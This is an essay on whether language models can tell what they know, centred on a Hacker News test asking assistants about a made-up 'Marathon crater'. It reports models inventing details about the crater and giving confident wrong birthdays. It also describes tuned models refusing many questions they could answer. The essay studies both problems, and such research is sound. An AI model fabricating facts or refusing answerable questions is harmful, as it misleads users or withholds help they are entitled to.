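# Do language models know what they know? What a question about a made-up crater measures

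## The made-up crater question and the two readings of the answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People who want to know how far they can trust an assistant sometimes ask it about a fabricated entity, meaning a person, place or thing that somebody made up for the test. The assistant may admit that it has nothing to report, or it may describe the thing as though it were real. "Tell me about the Marathon crater" is a question of this kind. A user called thatjoeoverthr posted it on 24 April 2025 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in reply to owendarko's *Ask HN* (2025), a thread that invited readers to share a prompt that stumps every model. (A prompt is the text that a user types to a model.)

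According to thatjoeoverthr, the question tests self-awareness. The poster said the correct answer is "I don't know", which a two-year-old would get right, while a language model describes a crater. The poster limited this claim to the model itself, since a chat application with web search can look up the name, and suggested starting the question with "Without looking it up" when asking ChatGPT. Other users disagreed about what an invented crater reveals, and the main point of disagreement was how a model comes to answer questions.

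### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models work by predicting the next word. The program assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could follow the text so far, adds one of the likelier candidates, and starts again. Developers train the model in two stages. In the first, they adjust its internal numbers over an enormous body of text so that the words that actually come next get higher probabilities. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained to act as an assistant. If someone types the crater question into a base model, it may well continue with a second question, as on a quiz sheet.

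The second stage, instruction tuning, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give the model examples of good answers to imitate, or they have people or other programs score its answers and then adjust it towards answers that score well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call the two stages pretraining and post-training, and say that developers often want post-training to reduce false statements.

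Those false statements are called hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, use the word for plausible falsehoods. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, defines it more broadly as any false information that a language model outputs. In an example similar to the crater question, the notes describe asking the model Claude Sonnet 4 what "PGGB" stands for. Its suggestions included a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" that does not exist. An abstention is an answer that does not give the requested fact, such as "I don't know" or "I can't find such a crater".

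Models also fail to abstain when the subject is real. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. This is in one respect harder to excuse than an invented answer about the crater, because the instruction expressly allowed the model to withhold an answer. "Tell me about the Marathon crater" doesn't offer that option, and it presupposes that the crater exists.

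The poster gave two reasons why the crater question works, each belonging to a different stage of training. One is that people write down what they know and leave out what they don't, so a model that learns from their writing has little from which to learn where its own knowledge stops. The claim about what people write is too strong, since plenty of them write that they don't know something. But such a sentence describes the writer's knowledge, not the model's, and nobody who wrote the training text could have told the model whether it has the missing fact.

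The other reason is the way chat models open their replies. The poster says instruction tuning teaches them to begin with something like "Certainly! The Marathon Crater is a geological formation". The model then has to continue that sentence, and every likely continuation, such as "in Greece" or "on Mars", is false. The poster calls this commitment bias. The claim is about how models habitually reply, so it would hold even for a model that had ample internal evidence, before the first word, that the name was unfamiliar.

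### What the models answered, and what exists under the name

Users of the site tried the prompt and posted the responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro invented details about a crater. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o4-mini-high and xAI's Grok 3 pointed instead to Marathon Valley, a real place on Mars. So even in the week it was posted, the prompt did not stump every model, and models did not inevitably commit to a false opening.

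How wrong the invented answers were depends on whether a real crater is named Marathon. NASA's *Earth Impact Database* lists none on Earth, with no entries between Maple Creek in Saskatchewan and Marquez in Texas. Nor is there one among the Martian crater names approved by the International Astronomical Union (IAU), which go directly from Maraldi to Marbach. But the name would fit the IAU's rules. According to *Categories for Naming Features on Planets and Satellites*, Martian craters up to about 60 kilometres across are named after small towns and villages, and Marathon in Greece would qualify. A reader with a fair knowledge of planetary science could therefore take "Marathon crater" for a real one.

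Marathon Valley, an informal name, lies on the western rim of Endeavour Crater, which is 22 kilometres across. NASA's rover Opportunity passed the length of a marathon, 42.195 kilometres, on 24 March 2015 as it neared the valley, according to *Opportunity's Approach to 'Marathon Valley'* (2015), an image page from JPL, the laboratory that ran the mission. The rover entered the valley that July, and JPL's *Mars Rover Opportunity's Panorama of 'Marathon Valley'* (2016) explains that the team chose the name because the two events fell so close together. The test's choice of name therefore creates a complication, because someone who asks about a Marathon crater may be misremembering this valley.

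Claude 3.7 Sonnet put its crater in Ontario, and there is a real impact structure there too. NASA lists one at the Slate Islands in Lake Superior, 30 kilometres wide and about 450 million years old. A town called Marathon stands on the lake's north shore, not far to the east. Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model combined the town and the impact structure or simply produced a likely-sounding location. The crater is a hallucination either way, though combining two real places would be a different failure from inventing one.

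Rewording the question changed some of the answers. One version asked when Marathon Crater was discovered and added that a rough estimate would do. GPT-4o replied that Opportunity had discovered it, that the rover arrived in April 2015, and that the name commemorates the marathon distance. The rover, the year and the reason for the name fit Marathon Valley, but the landform and the month are wrong. Gemini 2.5 mentioned Marathon Valley but still treated the crater as real, estimating that it was discovered between 2011 and 2014. The reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, is the hardest to grade. It declined to give a date, saying it had no reliable information, but also affirmed that Marathon Crater was a crater on Mars. It would therefore pass if graded on abstention but fail if graded on belief in the crater.

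This evidence is anecdotal. Individual users typed the prompt into whatever product they had, and a model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. The models have also been retired or replaced by newer ones. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and o4-mini from ChatGPT in February 2026 and GPT-4.5 in June, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 19 February 2026 as the retirement date of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The posted answers therefore don't show how a current assistant would answer the crater question. They are still of interest because the argument they started applies to any model and any made-up name.

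### The objection and the two readings

A user called NitpickLawyer objected that the prompt shows only that developers tune models to answer, not that the models lack self-awareness. This tuning can help users. People misspell or half-remember names, and a model that refused every name it could not match exactly would fail many users with good questions. Somebody who types "Marathon crater" and means the valley is better off with a model that makes the connection. On this view, the readiness to answer is a design choice with a drawback, which the crater question exposes.

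Another participant in owendarko's thread, imoreno, had a similar complaint about how models handle nonsensical requests in general. Imoreno wrote that a model asked for a flying submarine will start building one. Imoreno suspected this happens because developers test models on exams written for humans, which rarely include questions that should be answered by explaining why they make no sense. Imoreno expected that training on many such answers would help, but that it might also make the model reject sensible questions.

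Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that differ only in how they handle uncertainty. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses whenever it is unsure. B gets some guesses right and loses nothing on the rest, so it scores higher, and developers who optimise for such tests will tend to produce models like B. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also argue that both next-word prediction and scoring by accuracy reward unwarranted guessing.

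The two sides of the dispute can now each have an exact statement.

The self-knowledge reading is that a model's answer to a question about a made-up entity shows whether the model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

The trained-response reading: a model's answer to a question about a fabricated entity shows only which kind of reply instruction tuning rewarded.

Without the word "only" in the trained-response reading, both readings could be true of the same answer. Hardly anyone doubts that instruction tuning affects whether a model says "I don't know", and a defender of the self-knowledge reading can accept this. The word "only" adds the claim that the answer carries no information about what the model can tell about its own knowledge.

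Model B is a problem for the self-knowledge reading. It differs from A in what it does when unsure, so it may be just as able as A to separate what it knows from what it doesn't, but it would still invent a crater when asked about the Marathon crater. A model with no self-knowledge can also abstain correctly. Kalai and colleagues mention, for a different purpose, a degenerate model that outputs "I don't know" to every question. It would give thatjoeoverthr's correct answer every time, and it would give the same answer about Endeavour Crater, which is real.

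These are imaginary models, but the thread also contains a real example of a model failing to use a fact that it could state when asked directly. The user mncharity asked Microsoft's Copilot for the volume of one mole of argon at 400 kelvin and 10 gigapascals, a pressure at which argon is solid. Copilot mentioned that real-gas effects might matter at that pressure, but started from the ideal gas law, which does not apply to a solid. When mncharity then asked what state the argon was in, Copilot correctly answered that it was solid. This is a single exchange, and it concerns a fact about argon, whereas the crater question concerns the model's own ignorance. Still, it shows that it is risky to infer from one bad answer that a model lacks the relevant information.

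The self-knowledge reading also has evidence, and the best so far is the birthday question. DeepSeek-V3 was told to respond only if it knew the date, yet it guessed all three times. If pressure to answer were the only cause of the guessing, that instruction should have relieved some of the pressure. A defender of the trained-response reading can reply that tuning may have made guessing so strong a habit that one clause in a prompt does not undo it. That may be right, but it needs evidence beyond the answers themselves, since a strong enough habit could explain any invented answer.

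Comparisons with people are less helpful than they seem. The original comment makes a claim about a two-year-old, but thatjoeoverthr cited no study of children to support it. Adults don't always admit when they don't know something. Kalai and colleagues point out that students bluff in written exams, giving plausible answers they have little confidence in. Students do this because of how exams are marked, and nobody concludes that they can't tell what they haven't revised.

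The poster replied to NitpickLawyer, and another user, byearthithatius, took a position between theirs. The original comment is already compatible with a middle position. Its remark about training text concerns what a model could ever learn about its own ignorance, which is the subject of the self-knowledge reading. Its remark about replies that open with "Certainly!" describes a habit that comes from instruction tuning, and that habit could lead a model to describe a Marathon crater whether or not the model knows what it knows.

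## What it would mean for a model to know what it knows

People use "knowing what it knows" for several abilities, four of which matter for the crater question. Saying that a model has each one is a stronger claim than saying it has the one before, and an experiment that supports a weaker claim may be no evidence for a stronger one.

### Four grades of self-knowledge

The weakest claim, called tracking, is that a model's reports about what it knows match what it can recall. Recall here means producing a correct fact learned in training. To test for tracking, a researcher has to measure, for each question in a set, whether the model can answer correctly and whether it says it can. The set has to include things the model knows as well as things it doesn't, because otherwise a model that says "I don't know" to everything could get full marks. A single question about one crater can't show whether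 a model's reports track its recall.

Some tests of "self-knowledge" instead measure whether a model recognises questions that have no definite answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) mixed 1,032 such questions, including whether we are alone in the universe, with 2,337 answerable ones. They scored models on how well the models picked out the unanswerable questions by expressing uncertainty. GPT-4 scored about 75 per cent on a sample, and two human volunteers averaged about 85. But a model can learn, as a fact about astronomy, that nobody knows whether we are alone in the universe, and say so without any information about the gaps in its own memory.

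A model's reports about what it knows can also be partly accurate because they follow a crude rule. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people who have Wikipedia pages. The more visitors a person's page had, the more consistently the models answered, with a correlation of 0.72. Someone could therefore use page views alone to make a fair guess at which birth dates the models would give consistently. A model would be following the same rule if it reported knowing about famous people but not obscure ones. Its reports would partly match its recall, even though it hadn't checked whether it could recall a particular date.

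Registration is the claim that some state inside the model reflects whether the fact is available, and that the model's report depends on that state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls such dependence grounding, meaning that if the internal state were different, the description would change accordingly. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it was trained to. To test for registration, a researcher has to change the internal state while keeping the question the same, and see whether the report changes.

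To count as introspection, a model's report of its own state must also reach it by a route that an outside observer couldn't use. Suppose a model writes down three different birthdays for someone and then concludes that it doesn't know the date. This isn't introspection, because although the model's uncertainty led to the conclusion, anyone who read the three dates could have concluded the same.

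Some researchers would include a case like this. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. They accept an example in which Google's Gemini correctly estimated, from the style of its own replies, that its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, was low. Lindsey would reject the example because he requires that the state's influence on the report not pass through the model's output. The stricter rule is more useful here, because a report that an outsider could have written from the same text gives no reason to think the model has access to its internal states that the outsider lacks.

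Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set an even stricter requirement: the model must represent its internal state as a state, not just be influenced by it. They point out that a model that labels reviews as positive or negative relies on its internal states, yet nobody calls that introspection. They also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule could be highly accurate without monitoring anything in the relevant sense, so accuracy alone can't establish introspection. At a minimum, a test has to compare the model with an observer who sees the same text but not the model's internal states, and researchers dispute what the existing comparisons show.

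The strongest claim is that being unsure feels like something to the model, as it does to a person with a name on the tip of the tongue. No test of models' answers about made-up craters can settle whether this is true. Researchers often treat people's reports of their experiences as the best evidence available, but language models learn from vast numbers of such reports and can reproduce them. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. A model's "I'm honestly not sure" could be the same kind of imitation. Even proof of introspection would not settle the question, because it would show only that a certain state causes a certain report. Lindsey explicitly leaves subjective experience aside, and Comșa and Shanahan chose a definition of introspection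 that doesn't imply consciousness.

In the crater argument, "self-awareness" means tracking and registration. The poster's evidence is about tracking, since it shows models inventing a crater when they should admit ignorance. The poster's point about training text is about registration, because it implies that nothing in the model would register the gap. The comparison with a two-year-old, who has experiences, may suggest something richer, but the argument doesn't depend on experience or introspection. Someone who wants an assistant to admit ignorance has no reason to care whether it discovers that ignorance by introspection or by reading its own notes.

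### Not knowing of a crater and knowing there is none

The crater question has two good short answers: "I don't know of such a crater" and "There is no such crater." The truth of the first depends on what the speaker can recall, while the second is a claim about the world whose truth doesn't depend on the speaker.

Graders often count different kinds of reply together. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about things that don't exist, counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, admits a lack of knowledge, points out a problem with the question or asks for more context. This makes sense for measuring how often models mislead their users, but it is too coarse for finding out whether a model knows what it knows.

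In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) distinguished closed worlds, where a program has a complete list, from open ones, where it doesn't. They were working on SCHOLAR, an early computer program that taught geography. If a complete catalogue of Moon rocks contains no basalt, the right answer to "Were any basaltic rocks brought back?" is "no". But if the program has no American volcanoes in its memory, it would be wrong to conclude that America has none, and "I don't know" is a better answer.

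Whether a set is closed depends on who is answering. Collins and colleagues observe that most American adults know Moldavia isn't a US state, because they would recognise every state's name, but can't say whether some American town has that name. Anyone who consults the Earth Impact Database and the IAU's list can treat the recognised craters on Earth and the approved names on Mars as closed sets, but a model answering from memory has no guarantee that its list is complete.

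People also reach a "no" by finding something that conflicts with the question. Collins and colleagues quote a person who, when asked whether Philadelphia is in New Jersey, replied that it is in Pennsylvania. The person had recalled one Philadelphia and assumed it was the only one, but there is another in Mississippi. The replies that pointed to Marathon Valley are much like this. They were the most helpful ones posted, but they depend on something the model found, so they are weak evidence about whether it can detect that it has found nothing.

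### If it existed, I would have heard of it

A person can also conclude that something doesn't exist without having a complete list or a conflicting fact. They search their memory, find nothing, and judge that they would remember the thing if it were real. Collins and colleagues call this the lack-of-knowledge inference. In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he hadn't, because he would have remembered it. Failing to remember a handshake with a minor diplomat would have been much weaker evidence that it never happened.

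Gentner and Collins then tested which circumstances strengthen the inference. They gave 14 students short stories and asked them to rate how likely an event was, from −5 for certainly not to +5 for certainly. In one story, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but doesn't remember ever seeing a robin, and the students rated the chance that she had seen one and forgotten. Across all the stories, the average rating was 1.26 when the students heard nothing about the character's memory and −0.78 when they heard that the character couldn't remember the event. When the character couldn't remember, the average was about neutral, at −0.10, for novices in the subject and −1.46 for experts. The failure to remember also lowered ratings more for memorable events, such as seeing a robin, than for less memorable ones, such as seeing a wren.

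The sample was small, and the students were judging other people's memories, not their own. It is also unclear how people decide they know a subject well enough to make the inference. They may notice how much else from the subject comes to mind. In a second experiment, Gentner and Collins varied whether the character remembered two similar things or five. The failure to remember should have been more telling with five, but the students treated it as less telling. The researchers suspected the longer lists had drawn the students' attention away from what the character knew.

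A little probability shows why this judgement matters so much. Let p be the chance that the crater exists, before any search of memory, and let h be the chance that the model would recall it if it did. Assume also that the model never "recalls" a crater that doesn't exist. After a failed search, the chance that the crater exists is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)].

If p is one half and h is 0.95, a failed search lowers the chance that the crater exists to about 5 per cent. If h is only 0.1, the chance is still about 47 per cent, barely lower than before the search. To conclude "There is no such crater" this way, a model needs an estimate of h, which is a fact about its own memory. The conclusion therefore requires more self-knowledge than "I don't know of one", even though it sounds like a plain statement about the world.

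The philosopher Sanford Goldberg set out conditions under which absence-based inferences are reliable. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists five. There must be a source, it must cover the subject reliably, it must have had enough time to report the thing in question, it must not have reported it, and the person must be in a position to receive what it reports. For a language model, the source is the training text, and the time condition fails for a crater named too recently to appear in it. The last condition can fail even for names that are in the training text, because the model may be unable to recall anything about them.

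The inference is therefore fairly safe for a large, much-discussed crater on Earth but unreliable for a small one on Mars, where Marathon would be an ordinary name. People misjudge such cases too. Collins and colleagues describe someone who knew that Venezuela produced oil, remembered no other important producer in South America, and concluded that no other country there made money from oil. Other countries did, in smaller amounts.

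### Answering a question about oneself by looking at the world

One philosophical account of how people know their own beliefs fits the crater question closely. The philosopher Gareth Evans considered how someone answers when asked whether they think there will be a third world war. They think about the state of the world, just as they would if asked whether there will be a war, rather than inspecting their beliefs. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a review of Alex Byrne's book *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, quotes Evans's general point that I find out whether I believe something by using whatever procedure I have for finding out whether it is true. Philosophers call this transparency, and the Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) ranks it among the more promising explanations of people's special access to their own minds.

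A model that followed Evans would respond to "Do you know of a Marathon crater?" by trying to recall the crater. This works well for a famous crater, because the model recalls facts about it and answers yes. For the Marathon crater, the model recalls nothing. Evans's procedure then gives no further guidance, because it derives a belief about oneself from a conclusion about the world, and the model has no such conclusion. To arrive at "I don't know of one", the model has to use a fact about itself, that its search failed.

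A model has registration if it says "I don't know" because it tried to recall the crater and failed, and would have described the crater if it had succeeded. It seems fair to call this a modest kind of self-knowledge. The failure has to change the reply, because the models that invented details had no Marathon crater to recall either, and they carried on with likely words. Singh and colleagues regard transparency as easier to satisfy than the inner monitoring they are looking for, and their criticism isn't aimed at it.

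It is also unclear what such a reply is about. *Two Approaches to Transparency* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, asks what a person who answers "yes" to Evans's question has made a judgement about, and gives the world as one possibility. Similarly, a model that answers "no" when asked whether it knows of a Marathon crater may have judged that there is no such crater, rather than judged anything about its own knowledge.

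Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that considering a question may create a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. This is a particular danger for chat models. If a model has just described a Marathon crater and someone then asks whether it knows of one, it can most easily answer from its own description.

### Four craters

Comparing several craters makes the difference between the two short answers easier to see. Chicxulub in Mexico is famous because geologists link the impact that made it to the extinction of the dinosaurs. Maple Creek in Saskatchewan is real but obscure. Mount Franklin, a volcano with a crater, stands on an island that Jules Verne invented for his novel *The Mysterious Island*. The Marathon crater is the made-up one. The table shows whether each answer is true when a model works from memory alone.

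| Crater | "I don't know of it" | "There is no such crater" |
|---|---|---|
| Chicxulub | False for any well-read model | False |
| Maple Creek | Depends on the model | False |
| Verne's Mount Franklin | False for a model that can recall the novel | True |
| Marathon | True | True |

A model that abstains from every question will get Chicxulub wrong, because that crater is real. Verne's volcano shows that a model can know a good deal about something that doesn't exist. The best answer describes the volcano and says that it comes from a novel. If the model said "I don't know of it", it would be wrong about its own knowledge. Describing the volcano as a real place would be a geographical error.

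Maple Creek is the most useful case for testing self-knowledge. The right report about the crater depends on what each model can recall, so a grader has to find that out first. A model that has learned to say that anything with an unfamiliar name doesn't exist would wrongly deny that Maple Creek exists, but would get full marks on the Marathon crater for the same habit.

For the Marathon crater, both short answers are true, so a correct reply doesn't show whether the model judged its own memory, judged whether the crater exists, or had a habit of denial. A later model whose training text included the Hacker News thread could know the crater as a well-known trick question, and "I don't know of it" would then be false.

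### When the answer depends on the wording

Models often answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly, so a model can't always be said simply to recall a fact or not. Jacomy and Borra asked their birthday question in 32 slightly different ways, for example with "precise" instead of "exact" or with a lower-case first letter. In July 2023, GPT-4 gave the right date in 54.4 per cent of its answers. When all 32 answers about a person agreed, it was right 90.8 per cent of the time.

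Jacomy and Borra argue that a model knows a fact only if its answer is true and not a matter of luck, and that giving the same answer to every wording of the question rules out luck. By this standard, GPT-4 knew Steve Jobs's birthday. Consistent answers can still be false. Falcon-7B, a much smaller model, gave the same date under every wording for each of 20 people but was right about only one of them.

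Requiring the right answer for every wording is also too strict. A random guess at a birthday is almost never right, so a model that gives the right date for 30 of 32 wordings has stored it in some form, even though it fails to retrieve it for the other two. It makes more sense to treat knowing as a matter of degree, measured by the share of ordinary wordings that produce the right answer. A model that is right in one wording and wrong in another then partly knows the fact, and an accurate report would be "I think so, but I may be wrong". A test of tracking should compare the model's reports with that share, not with a single attempt.

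Jacomy and Borra are more pessimistic. They say that any self-knowledge a model learns will be as inconsistent as its other answers, because it consists of answers too. That doesn't follow, because a model could give a different date for each wording of a question and still say "I'm not sure" every time, which would be good tracking of what it doesn't know.

ChatGPT didn't manage this when tested in April 2024. It gave several different birthdays for the American musician Jon Micah Sumrall. When asked whether it knew the date with certainty, it sometimes said yes and sometimes no, but most often it suggested that it didn't know and gave a date anyway. But when asked about Zuhaitz Herry, a made-up name, it sometimes replied that it couldn't find anyone called that. It could admit ignorance more readily about an invented person than about the birthday of a real one whose band it could name.

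## How training shapes what a model says about an unfamiliar name

The trained-response reading is easier to judge when its steps stand apart:

1. Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant, so the tuning settles what kind of reply a user gets.
2. Instruction tuning, as developers have mostly practised it, rewards answers more than abstentions.
3. A model tuned this way will answer a question about an unfamiliar name even if something inside it registers that the name is unfamiliar.
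4. Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know", and it then abstains because they rewarded abstention.
5. So whichever reply a model gives to the crater question, the reply shows only what the tuning rewarded.

*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a popular version of the argument and compares models to pupils who guess in tests. But a pupil can usually tell you afterwards which answers were guesses, and the comparison doesn't show that a model could.

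There is good evidence that training has rewarded models for answering, and that developers can train them to abstain. The word "only" in the conclusion is a problem, though, because a useful assistant has to abstain for some names and answer for others.

### Why correct answers can teach guessing

Suppose someone writing example answers for a developer looks up the Maple Creek crater and correctly states its diameter. The developer then trains the model to make that sentence more probable after the question. If the model already has the figure, the example teaches it to state what it can recall. If it doesn't, the training may mostly strengthen a pattern found in thousands of other examples, answering a question about an obscure thing with a confident sentence that contains a number.

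The writer can't prevent this because they can't see which facts the model has learned. Writing "I don't know" about every crater they haven't heard of would be no better, since it would train the model not to give facts it may well have learned.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) blame this mismatch for hallucination. To test its effect, they tuned three base models from the LLaMA family on questions with correct answers, then asked about made-up concepts, using a prompt that expressly allowed refusal. The tuned models refused about 1, 21 and 2 per cent of the questions, compared with 7, 2 and 5 per cent for the base models. Tuning on answers therefore made refusals rarer in two models and more common in the third, but mostly left these models as ready to answer as they were before. That is a weaker claim than the one the argument makes, though developers are still responsible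 for not having trained the habit away.

The effect may also depend on how long the tuning lasts. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which tuning a model on facts new to it lowered its hallucination rate at first and raised it later.

### When an answer pays

When developers tune a model by reward, they have to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the penalty and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

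Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right. On average, answering earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering gives a higher expected score when this amount is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt on both sides cancels, leaving p > t.

At t = 0 an error loses no points, so it is worth guessing whenever there is any chance of being right. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts and earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the 0 points for "I don't know". At t = 0.75 an error loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the later article in *Nature* has the right figure.) A model that is 60 per cent sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. At 80 per cent it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

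No location or age for the made-up Marathon crater can be right, so p is 0 and, under this rule, an invented description scores the same as "I don't know" even when wrong answers aren't penalized. Scoring by accuracy does reward guessing about real things, though, and that habit carries over to a name for which no guess can succeed, unless the model treats such names differently.

Of ten well-known tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most. Tests affect models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. Kalai and colleagues say in a plain-language summary for OpenAI that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong,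 while its GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy.

They also tried the stated-penalty idea on four models from around late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each SimpleQA question came with its scoring rule, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, so instructions could change how readily they answered. But they didn't abstain enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model gave were right. This result is compatible with both readings. The models adjusted to the reward on offer, which fits the trained-response reading, but they also misjudged how often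 they would be right, which is a failure of self-knowledge.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Many developers now add another training stage, in which a model works through problems at length and a program rewards it for a correct final answer. If the program neither rewards abstentions nor penalizes errors, it applies the scoring rule at t = 0.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured how such training affects abstention. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, for reasons such as a false premise, missing essential information or the lack of a known answer. They tested 20 models and used another language model to judge whether each reply was an abstention. Its judgments agreed with those of human graders 88 per cent of the time. The main measure was the share of these questions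 on which a model abstained.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the assistants they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B was built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24 per cent lower on average after the reasoning training. It fell even on mathematics, where the training had made s1.1 more accurate on problems that have answers. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose further, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another.

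The developers of Tülu 3 had released a copy of the model after each training stage, so the researchers could also track how one model's abstention changed during training. Training on example answers and training on people's preferences both raised abstention for most kinds of question. The main exception was problems with missing information. The final stage, which used rewards for checkable answers, lowered abstention. The effect of instruction tuning is therefore more complicated than rewarding answering, and depends on what each stage contains.

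The notes that reasoning models wrote before answering often expressed doubt, yet their final answers were definite. This seems to fit the trained-response reading. However, some of the doubt may also be a trained habit, because developers trained s1.1 to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. When the researchers counted doubt in the notes as abstention, the models also appeared to abstain more often from questions they should have answered.

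Kirichenko and colleagues found that an instruction describing when not to answer raised abstention without causing many more unwarranted refusals. They doubt that this repairs what they call a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. The result fits that diagnosis poorly, because a model that can't distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions should refuse more of both when encouraged to abstain, and here the extra refusals were mostly warranted. However, the instruction may have supplied some of the missing judgement by describing the situations to look for. Most of these questions also test whether a model detects a fault in the question, which is a different skill from detecting a gap in its memory.

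### How developers teach a model to abstain

Harmlessness training can rely on people to say which replies are harmful. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can't sort questions into known and unknown in the same way, because what is known depends on the model. Developers therefore question the model before writing the training examples.

Meta described its procedure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), under the principle that tuning should teach a model to "know what it knows" and should not add knowledge. It has six steps:

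1. Take a passage from the text on which the base model trained.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Collect several answers to the question from Llama 3, without the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 grade the answers against the passage.
5. Have Llama 3 also grade how informative each answer is.
6. Where the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal, and use it as the training example.

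The informativeness check selects confident, specific errors, because vague answers don't need the same correction. Every question comes from the training text, so the procedure teaches the model to refuse questions about things it has read about but failed to retain. If a model trained this way declines to describe the made-up Marathon crater, it has generalized to fabricated names, which the procedure doesn't include.

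Zhang and colleagues' method, R-Tuning, also begins with a quiz. The researchers ask the model every question in a training set once and sort the questions by whether it gets them right. They then tune the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" for the questions it got right and "I am unsure" for the others. At test time, the model answers a question and is then asked whether it is sure. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) used R-Tuning as one of two ways to train refusal, citing its broad adoption. The R-Tuning versions refused 96 to 99 per cent of the questions about made-up concepts, which the ordinarily tuned models had usually answered.

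Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that needs no correct answers to sort the questions. They asked each question ten times and calculated the entropy of the replies, a measure of how widely they vary:

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the ten replies that give answer a. Ten identical replies give u = 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or about 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest entropy got "I am unsure". Models trained on these labels usually ranked their right answers above their wrong ones at least as well as models trained on the graded labels. A model's inconsistency can therefore stand in for its ignorance, although a model that repeats the same error ten times will get "I am sure".

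Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, set a stricter standard. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat, a small assistant from Meta, each of about 88,000 trivia questions ten times, and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. They then trained the model to give one of its own correct answers to each known question, and to answer the rest with a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond its knowledge. The model was therefore trained to refuse even questions it had answered correctly nine times out of ten. When the researchers lowered the threshold, the trained model refused less often.

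By this standard, the original model knew the answers to 45 per cent of a set of new trivia questions. The trained model either answered correctly or rightly refused on 75 per cent of the set, but it also refused 43 per cent of the questions the original model had known. Further training that compared good and bad replies reduced the unnecessary refusals. A test called ALCUNA contains questions about artificial entities, created by altering the attributes of real ones. The trained model refused 98 per cent of 8,857 such questions, although its training had used only trivia questions about real things.

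### Blanket and conditional abstention

A 98 per cent refusal rate on invented things is impressive only if the model doesn't refuse everything. The model may follow a blanket policy, giving the same kind of reply to every name, or a conditional policy, abstaining for some names and answering for others.

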